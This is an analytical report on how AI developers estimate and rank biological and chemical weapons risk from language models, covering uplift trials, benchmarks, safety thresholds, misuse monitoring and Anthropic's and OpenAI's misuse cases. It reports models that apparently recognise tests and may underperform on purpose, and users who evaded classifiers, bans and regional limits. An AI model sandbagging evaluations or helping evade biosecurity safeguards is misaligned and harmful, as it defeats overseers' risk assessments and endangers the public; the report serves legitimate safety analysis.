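The estimate with safeguards assumes that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and keep them proprietary, and that the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The medians do not show how much of that reduction would come from the companies' own safeguards, which a developer would want to know when choosing where to spend money.

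The forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but within months the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top-performing group of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

A developer can take the forecast as evidence that this group regarded the result as a serious warning, but not that the result itself would raise the true risk fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. Someone who thinks a result is ten years away may take its early arrival as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in every respect, and raise their forecast for that reason. The test might also be easier to pass than the experts supposed when they linked it to an epidemic.

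Later evidence supports some caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 after they saw the results of a laboratory trial. They also thought the likelihood would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as one barrier among several. Righetti's scenario is more alarming, with eleven times as many capable people and seven times the risk, although part of that increase comes from his assumption about willingness.

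### Pathway diagrams

A developer can also map a pathway without putting numbers on it. Chin calls this *risk pathway modelling*, which traces how a risk progresses step by step from its source to the final harm. The analyst lists a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the causes that connect them. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin puts the capability at the start because it can lead to useful medical research as easily as to a weapon.

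A diagram of the steps leading to an attack helps a developer see where a defence could stop it. In a simple diagram, a person forms an intent, seeks help from a model, obtains a weapon and uses it. The developer can refuse help at the second stage, suppliers and police can intervene at the third, and public health agencies can limit the harm after the fourth. If several routes pass through one stage, a defence there applies to all of them, and the analyst can see this without knowing how likely any route is.

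Diagrams are also easier to discuss with specialists, who may know a lot about one stage but not how to express that knowledge as a percentage. Righetti uses a similar method before introducing numbers. He divides the work into broad stages, rates the difficulty of each in words, and notes how far experts agree and how good the evidence is. Many of the experts he interviewed told him that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack succeeds only when the holes line up.

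A diagram can't be used to rank pathways. Pathway A would look much like pathway C, and a step that an attacker almost never gets past is drawn with the same arrow as an easy one. A pathway with six routes can also look more dangerous than a pathway with one, even if the single route is more likely to work than the other six together.

Verbal labels can also hide doubtful judgments, and readers can overlook a doubtful label more easily than a death toll that is obviously too low. Chin classifies the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. This classification is hard to reconcile with an epidemic, or with almost any attack on the public.

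### Do the numbers give false precision?

Experts have long disputed whether this kind of calculation is suitable for terrorism. Engineers developed it for machines, where they can count how often a part fails, but an attacker reacts to defences and may choose another target or weapon. Righetti acknowledges the dispute and notes that many specialists favour a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines numbers with a discussion of the threat in words.

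The critics can point to experts who disagree even when they use similar models. Righetti gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. When the inputs are guesses, multiplying them adds nothing to what the analyst already believed, but it makes the result look like a measurement.

It will not soon become clear from events who was right, either. Another two quiet decades, like the historical record, would be consistent with very different probabilities, and would barely help distinguish Righetti's starting estimate from a risk seven times as high.

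Even a forecast about a more common event can be hard to score. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 per cent. By START's broad count such an attack did occur, since chemical attacks surged in Iraq in 2007, but anyone who meant a mass-casualty attack would say that none did.

Forecasts can also lose their caveats when they are quoted. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes its estimates of future biological catastrophes from a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and experts debated 59 questions about long-run risks. It treats these forecasts as the "gold standard", but acknowledges that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially. Later writers who quote the result may leave out this disagreement. Debate can also reduce the disagreement itself. In the institute's follow-up study, forecasts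 moved closer together once people had seen the trial results and one another's answers, but a group can converge on a wrong number.

Developers could also manipulate these estimates. If a company lowers each of six inputs by a third, each may still look reasonable, but multiplying them gives a final estimate more than 90 per cent lower. A developer that wants to release an AI model has an obvious reason to choose low inputs.

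A developer that leaves its guesses about likelihood and harm unstated still relies on them. A company that spends ten times as much on one pathway as on another has acted on a belief about their relative risk. If it describes a risk only as "very low but not negligible", one reader may think of 1 in 1,000 and another of 1 in 100,000, and they will not discover that they disagree.

Publishing numbers at least lets others find the mistakes. Readers can see the confusion over Righetti's operational success rate because he printed the figures, and they can put their own assumptions into an online version of his model. thezvi was able to challenge Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons step by step because Anthropic had given a range for each step. The risk of manipulation is another reason to publish, since outsiders can question six slanted inputs much more easily than a slanted verbal description.

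The reply is stronger, but it justifies only a modest use of the numbers. A developer should publish ranges with the inputs behind them, and check whether plausible changes to those inputs would alter the ranking. In the invented example, the gap between A and the other two pathways would remain even if the estimates contained large errors, so the developer can rely on it if deaths are what matter. Such errors could change the order of B and C, so the developer could sensibly treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which one a safeguard could block with less disruption to legitimate research.

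## What trials and capability tests show about AI assistance

A numerical risk model has many inputs, but a developer that tests its own AI model can measure only how much it improves an attacker's chance of success. Developers measure this with benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials. An automated *benchmark* tests the AI model alone on a fixed set of questions. In *red-teaming*, specialists work with the AI model on a realistic problem and judge how much it helped.

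Zhang, who proposed the six-attribute description of attackers, notes that each method makes different assumptions about the attacker. A virologist's benchmark question shows what a model could tell someone able to ask it. Specialist red-teamers are closer to a state programme or a well-funded team, while undergraduates in a trial are closer to a lone novice. A developer can use a result to rank pathways only if the people tested resemble the attackers who would use those pathways.

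*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring AI assistance separately for five tasks: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work, and recovering from failure. A model that helps greatly with planning may do little for an attacker whose main obstacle is the physical work.

### Planning on paper

Anthropic's two-day trial of Claude Opus 4 tested planning. Participants scored 63 per cent with the model and 25 per cent without it, a ratio of 2.53, which was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for the trial. All the participants, with or without the model, made critical mistakes that could cause a real attempt to fail.

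Whether the model passed depended heavily on the score of the control group, which worked without it. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same score from the group with the model would have given a ratio of 2.86, above the threshold. With a control score of 25 per cent, the highest possible ratio is 4, which would require perfect plans from the group with the model.

In its comparison of uplift studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also gives a ratio of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic announced on the same day as Opus 4. The trial probably ranked the two models by how much they helped, with Opus 4 ahead, more reliably than it measured how dangerous either was.

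The formula for added harm needs a probability of success, which a plan's score does not measure. Even if every plan contained a fatal mistake, so that the success rate was zero in both groups, this would not show that the model adds no harm. A real attacker has months, not two days, to find and correct mistakes, and a model that helps this much with a first draft may well help with the corrections.

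Earlier planning trials found less benefit from AI assistance. In a 2024 RAND exercise, Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided participants into fifteen teams, some with only the internet and some with both the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Anthropic also found no significant difference when it tested Claude 3 with thirty experts on a mix of CBRN tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but with samples this small, chance and differences in study design could explain part of the gap between these results and later ones.

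In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting says that typing a question and getting all the information together is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He is replying to sceptics who once argued that a model could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine couldn't. The people with internet access scored 25 per cent, which supports his view, at least for planning.

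A developer can also compare its model with a rival's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether novices planned better with its model Beam than with Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run). This design measures marginal risk rather than uplift. Reflection says that the results were not statistically significant and were affected by an outlier, and concludes only that neither model offers novices material uplift.

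Such a comparison doesn't support even that modest conclusion. It can show which model helps more, but the difference would still be small if both helped a great deal. A noisy trial that finds no difference may also have missed a real one.

### Working in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

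For eight weeks, participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together represent skills needed to make a virus. They had safety training but no scientific instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

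| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed: assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks completed: forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks completed: result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Success on the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who completed the programme | 79.7% | 62.5% |

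Hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks, and two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead of the other group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The statistical interval around the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, or an extra 10 people in every 100. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, assumed the same improvement for science graduates in his scenario where the risk of an epidemic is seven times higher. The trial suggests that such a large effect is unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

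After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the true effect was positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it is the best single estimate available of how much models of that generation helped novices in a laboratory.

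The same analysis put the ratio for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, so it would be wrong to estimate it by cubing 1.4, which gives 2.7. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, some twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to reliably detect a ratio of 1.4, which would mean a rise from 6.6 to 9.2 per cent.

AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded on one task about six days sooner. Speed could matter more for real attackers, since Righetti expects most attackers to give up within three months. The trial's participants had less reason to quit because the organisers paid them by the hour. Of those participants, 84 per cent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

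The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. A novice who passed every task would still have been far from having a weapon. Developers can therefore use the trial to assess whether AI helps with one possible bottleneck, but not with several others, such as getting materials.

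Other features of the trial make AI look less useful than it might be today. The participants used mid-2025 models, which were more than a year old by December 2026. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what a leading model could do. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

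### Answering difficult questions

Models of the same generation looked far more useful on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did a single longer task, either with or without AI.

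Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four benchmarks had scores from experts without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards.

The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some participants classed as novices had tested language models before, and a few found benchmark questions and answers online. Other design choices probably reduced the measured uplift. For one benchmark, the organisers gave every participant the key published paper, so people without AI had less to search for.

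In many cases, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. One explanation is that novices can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or don't know what to ask next. If so, the risk could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same. But practice alone may not be enough. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed on the one task where the researchers could check this.

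AI may help less as the work becomes more practical, but the three ratios (4.16 for written questions, 2.53 for plans and 1.4 for laboratory tasks) don't prove it. One compares accuracy, another marks on a rubric, and the last success rates, all with different participants and starting points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly.

Benchmarks that test the model alone are much cheaper than trials, so their results are more up to date. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virology. Each question requires identifying every correct statement in a list, and one mistake loses the whole question, which is partly why experts average only 21.6 per cent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) reported that the leading models scored about 52 per cent.

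By the autumn the best score was higher. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives OpenAI's model about 61 per cent, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The new OpenAI model also did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio describes these changes as mixed rather than a distinct step up.

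These figures come from a version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off, and they leave out questions it refused to answer. They measure how well the model can answer, not what a member of the public could get from it. They are also becoming less useful for deciding when a model has become dangerous, because when a model scores almost three times as high as the experts, another three points are weak evidence of whether a novice could build anything.

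Test designers are therefore turning to longer and less predictable tasks. SecureBio asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them, and some of the rebuilt tools outperformed the originals. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of the same model. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them.

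Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Both tests are more relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to High, because Critical covers new threats and work without human involvement. OpenAI calls both exploratory, so a high score is a reason to investigate further but does not by itself decide the model's classification.

### What specialists find when they use a model

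Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can substitute for a rare specialist. A multiple-choice test can't show that, so Anthropic asks specialists to work with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results that Anthropic reported in November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2.

The specialists worked through two research scenarios. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days (120 hours, assuming eight-hour days), compared with 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5.

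No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. The model saves a great deal of time, but the plans it helps with probably would not work.

This pattern matters for how a developer ranks novel weapons. If good judgement is the bottleneck, the model does not yet remove it. But a team that already has an excellent scientist could rely on that scientist for judgement and use the model for speed. Anthropic's threshold is based on whether a model can replace the specialist, so it may give too little weight to a model that makes an existing specialist much faster.

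*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that states gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a higher level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. A ratio from a trial with novices would not show this effect.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How well written tests indicate the risk depends partly on how much of the work relies on tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They argue that people can put much of what makes a technical project succeed into words, so language models can pass it on. After conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If they are right, novices are a more serious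 threat than the laboratory trial suggests, and a high score on a knowledge test is cause for concern.

The opposing view is that someone can read a correct instruction and still be unable to follow it. Brent and McKelvey examined the models' answers but did not test whether novices could act on them. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks do not measure the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires or the difficulty novices have using a model over a long project.

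Both sides can cite results from their trial. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. AI users also lost confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

However, the organisers had expected one core task to be hard because it partly depended on tacit knowledge, and it turned out to be the easiest. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at it, with no teacher. On another task, AI users struggled largely because the models often gave them wrong technical details. That was a failure of explicit knowledge, which a better model could correct. The low completion rate is therefore not good evidence that tacit knowledge will remain a barrier.

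Some written tests are meant to cover tacit knowledge. Zhang reports that when OpenAI ran one in August 2025, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But a written test can cover only the part of a skill that someone has written down, and that part is the least disputed.

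The dispute affects which attacker a developer should worry about most. If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, a model adds most to the danger from people who already have practical skill, such as a trained insider who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge. If the barrier is weak, novices matter more because there are far more of them. The trial's results slightly favour the view that the barrier is strong for mid-2025 models, but they are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model that gives accurate technical details.

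### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may underperform, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes as a confounding factor for uplift trials. A low score could therefore understate the model's ability.

The problem seems to be growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also saw more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

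GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on the biological tests for the High threshold and rose slightly on those for Critical. thezvi says the combination makes him worry about deliberate underperformance, though more because he worries about it generally than because of these scores. A small fall can have many innocent causes, but developers should still trust a high score more than a low one, since a model can underperform on purpose but can't easily score above its ability.

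### Most of the tests concern biology

Nearly all of this evidence is about biological weapons. Most of the human studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cover biology alone. The main exception is Anthropic's 2024 trial with thirty experts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science research model, lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", and all eight are biological.

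These tests therefore can't show that biology should come first. To rank a biological pathway above a chemical one by added harm, a developer needs an estimate of uplift for both. Developers prioritized biology before testing it, and they now have several estimates for biology and almost none for chemistry. The results can still help rank pathways within biology, for example by suggesting that models help more with planning a known weapon than with judging whether a new one would work.

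Even within biology, coverage is uneven. Reflection's trial studied one pathogen, chosen partly because evidence about it would persuade the widest range of people. That is sensible for a company running a trial with twenty participants, but choosing this way favours pathways that already get the most attention. None of these trials would show whether a model is unusually helpful with a neglected pathway.

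### Deciding when the evidence is ambiguous

Developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs before the evidence is clear. The main decisions since May 2025 were:

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Threshold neither confirmed nor ruled out; stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 treated as reached; CB-2 not reached, but much less clearly than before |
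| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 treated as reached; CB-2 not reached |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High reached for biology and chemistry; Critical not reached |

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 set the pattern for the lower threshold. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reported that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protection but was applying it anyway. Sonnet 4, which provided less uplift, did not get it. Anthropic protected Opus 4 even though the planning trial's result was below its threshold of 2.8, so it did not treat that number as decisive. This was reasonable, because a few points in the control group could easily have changed the ratio.

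Anthropic calls a model CB-1 when it can't rule out the danger, but it has continued to judge that its models fall short of CB-2, the upper threshold, though it admits it isn't certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the model can't functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits work on novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 adds that this later model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

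One argument for this difference is that observing specific failures of judgement in the specialists' sessions is better than merely failing to find evidence of danger. But the approach also makes it easier for Anthropic to keep classifying a model as below the threshold. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning in February that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model has reached the next threshold. Zhang also cites machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. By that standard, a weakness observed in the sessions is good evidence about those sessions but weaker evidence about what a patient team could achieve with many attempts.

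In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's May rewrite made the threshold strictly harder to reach, since it counts only a model's ability to replace a leading specialist. He thinks that many smaller barriers together protect the public, and that a model could weaken several of them without being able to replace anyone.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but they were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the subjective judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

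The reviewers also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on one automated test. They calculated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. Models tend to do better on hard problems with more computing time, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger budget. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the model's ability or its budget limited the score.

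Their greatest concern was that Anthropic had not reported asking any outside body to check the chemical and biological assessment, although it had done so for other risks. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Help Net Security mentions their tests in connection with unsafe model behaviour, not weapons.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio chose its own methods, but it had only 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report. That is long enough to run benchmarks and have virologists question a model, but much too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, which took eight weeks, not counting data analysis. Laboratory trials are the most informative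 kind of test, but if developers keep releasing models this quickly, they will always have replaced the tested model by the time the results are ready.

thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves OpenAI's Critical rating, though he is not confident about the latter. What he wants to know is which higher score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects each new model to look like a small improvement on the last, and is not convinced that the current tests would catch the one that finally matters. Anthropic would not need a single number to answer him. It could say before testing the next model which of the disqualifying weaknesses would have to disappear, and how many specialists would have to agree that they had.

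## What has been seen in the use of deployed models

Once a model is released, its developer can look for real attackers among its users, whereas in a capability test a volunteer has to stand in for the attacker. OpenAI lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments, so what OpenAI finds this way could change which pathways it defends against first.

### How developers look for misuse

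Developers mostly use software to detect misuse of deployed models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that run on every product with a frontier model. When a filter flags an answer as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, which can bring in a human reviewer. OpenAI may then suspend the account. Anthropic's February risk report lists similar layers: classifiers that run during the conversation, "offline monitoring" outside it, and a threat intelligence team.

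Open threats are the easiest to catch. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was about to attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its human reviewers called the police, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. Someone planning an experiment or ordering supplies gives reviewers much less evidence. Anthropic found that each request from a Russian buyer of goods with both military and civilian uses looked mundane.

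Monitoring also misses some misuse. A developer can't see what people do with a rival's model, or with an open-weight model on their own computers. It can't review conversations that it has agreed not to store, and Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. Banning an account doesn't always keep the user out. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user for violent content about eight months before a mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI did not tell the police at the time, and the user opened a second account.

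### Anthropic's five biological cases

The most detailed public evidence on biological misuse is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

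| Who used Claude | Apparent purpose | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform, with work planned at a military institute | Funding for research that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the funding request, but Claude later helped edit research outputs |
| A researcher with a credible institution, outside the US | Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Blocked such work on stronger models, so it took place on the weakest ones |
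| A customer of another reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Funding for research on a family of dangerous viruses | Did not block it |
| A state-supported researcher | Designing toxins, with a stated medical aim | Mostly did not block it |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical aims | Mostly did not block it |

The models' help varied widely. In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a complete funding application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That saved a scientist a lot of work, but making a weapon would take much more than a funding application.

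In the first case, the investigation began when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application and reviewers noticed a link to a military institute. Investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

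Anthropic calls the people in these cases "working scientists" and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

Even scientists in a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A similar researcher today would have no malicious intent, so someone reading their conversations with an AI model might find no sign of it.

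The signs that worried Anthropic could also have innocent explanations. In all five cases, people got around its regional restrictions, but a scientist in a blocked country has to do that to use Claude at all, even for cancer research. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious, though scientists also keep quiet about unpublished or commercially valuable work. The military institute is probably the strongest sign, but armed forces also fund vaccine research.

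Two outside experts who reviewed the document before its release drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Dustin Volz of the New York Times quotes both in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military-linked research "was meant to be weaponised".

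Weber argues from the premise that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons. If he is right, some research at state institutions in those countries will serve weapons programmes. This makes the cases more worrying as a group, but it can't show which of the five, if any, belongs to such a programme. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes without qualification scientists using the models to develop biological weapons.

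### The 35 research efforts

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could be used to develop medicines or weapons.

McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 efforts as potentially concerning, but Anthropic did not say how many it found concerning. The total also depended on where Anthropic looked. A search limited to hostile states' institutions will find state-linked researchers but miss a novice working alone elsewhere.

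No one can calculate a rate from the five cases either, because Anthropic chose them from across its platform for being notable and novel, not typical. For hacking, by contrast, Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It has published no comparable count for biology, so outsiders can't tell whether the five cases are most of what it found or a small fraction.

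### Novices or trained researchers?

The people in Anthropic's five cases had scientific training, and several had links to state laboratories or research programmes. They look more like members of a well-resourced team or a state programme than like the novice in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons.

If these cases were typical of the threat, developers would have reason to rank expert and state pathways higher. Two of the five cases also concerned toxins, which have been tested much less than viruses. Anthropic's classifiers let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to prevent novices from acquiring known catastrophic weapons. A developer worried mainly about trained researchers would rely less on blocking particular answers and more on checking who its customers are. Anthropic similarly concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological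 capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

That conclusion about safeguards is stronger than any conclusion about who is most dangerous. A filter can't detect intent from a technical question, whoever asks it. But trained researchers are more visible than novices because they use a model for weeks and write documents that mention their institutions. In these cases they also broke regional rules, which gave Anthropic a reason to ban them even when it could not judge their science.

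In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices each ask a few guarded questions and 20 trained researchers each spend weeks on a project. If monitors notice 1 in 100 of the novices and half the researchers, they will find ten of each. The developer would see two groups of equal size, although there were fifty times as many novices as researchers.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, and software catches open threats most easily. But a novice who asks an obvious question and is refused makes a dull case study, so Anthropic could have blocked many such people without describing any of them.

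The cases may also involve no threat. If all five projects were legitimate, they are evidence that scientists in restricted countries want to use Claude, but not evidence about who wants a weapon. If a developer ranks threats by the harm its model adds, even a real state programme would rank low unless it gained something from the model. Anthropic estimated that the help in the second case was mainly clerical, which suggests that this researcher gained little.

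### What people asked ChatGPT

The evidence about OpenAI points towards less skilled users. A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since summer 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk for this reason, then lowered the rating in autumn 2025. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

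Biology and counterterrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges called some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). This is serious evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that the users could have built a weapon, because few of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks.

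It is also unclear how many of these people wanted a weapon. Some may have been curious, or testing what the chatbot would say. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell real efforts from tests. It also reports that users put similar questions to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. If that is right, Anthropic has also had users who ask openly about weapons, and its five case studies do not include them.

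The two companies' evidence therefore can't show whether there are more novices or experts. Anthropic picked a few elaborate cases, while the journalists counted users who asked about weapons and poisons. Neither published how much training a representative sample of users had.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and no US law required it to. The company says it alerts the authorities only when it finds an immediate and credible risk to others, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*. This policy protects people who ask out of curiosity, but it also means law enforcement does not check whether a user has bought equipment or has a history of violence. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents,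 including CBRN threats, within seven days.

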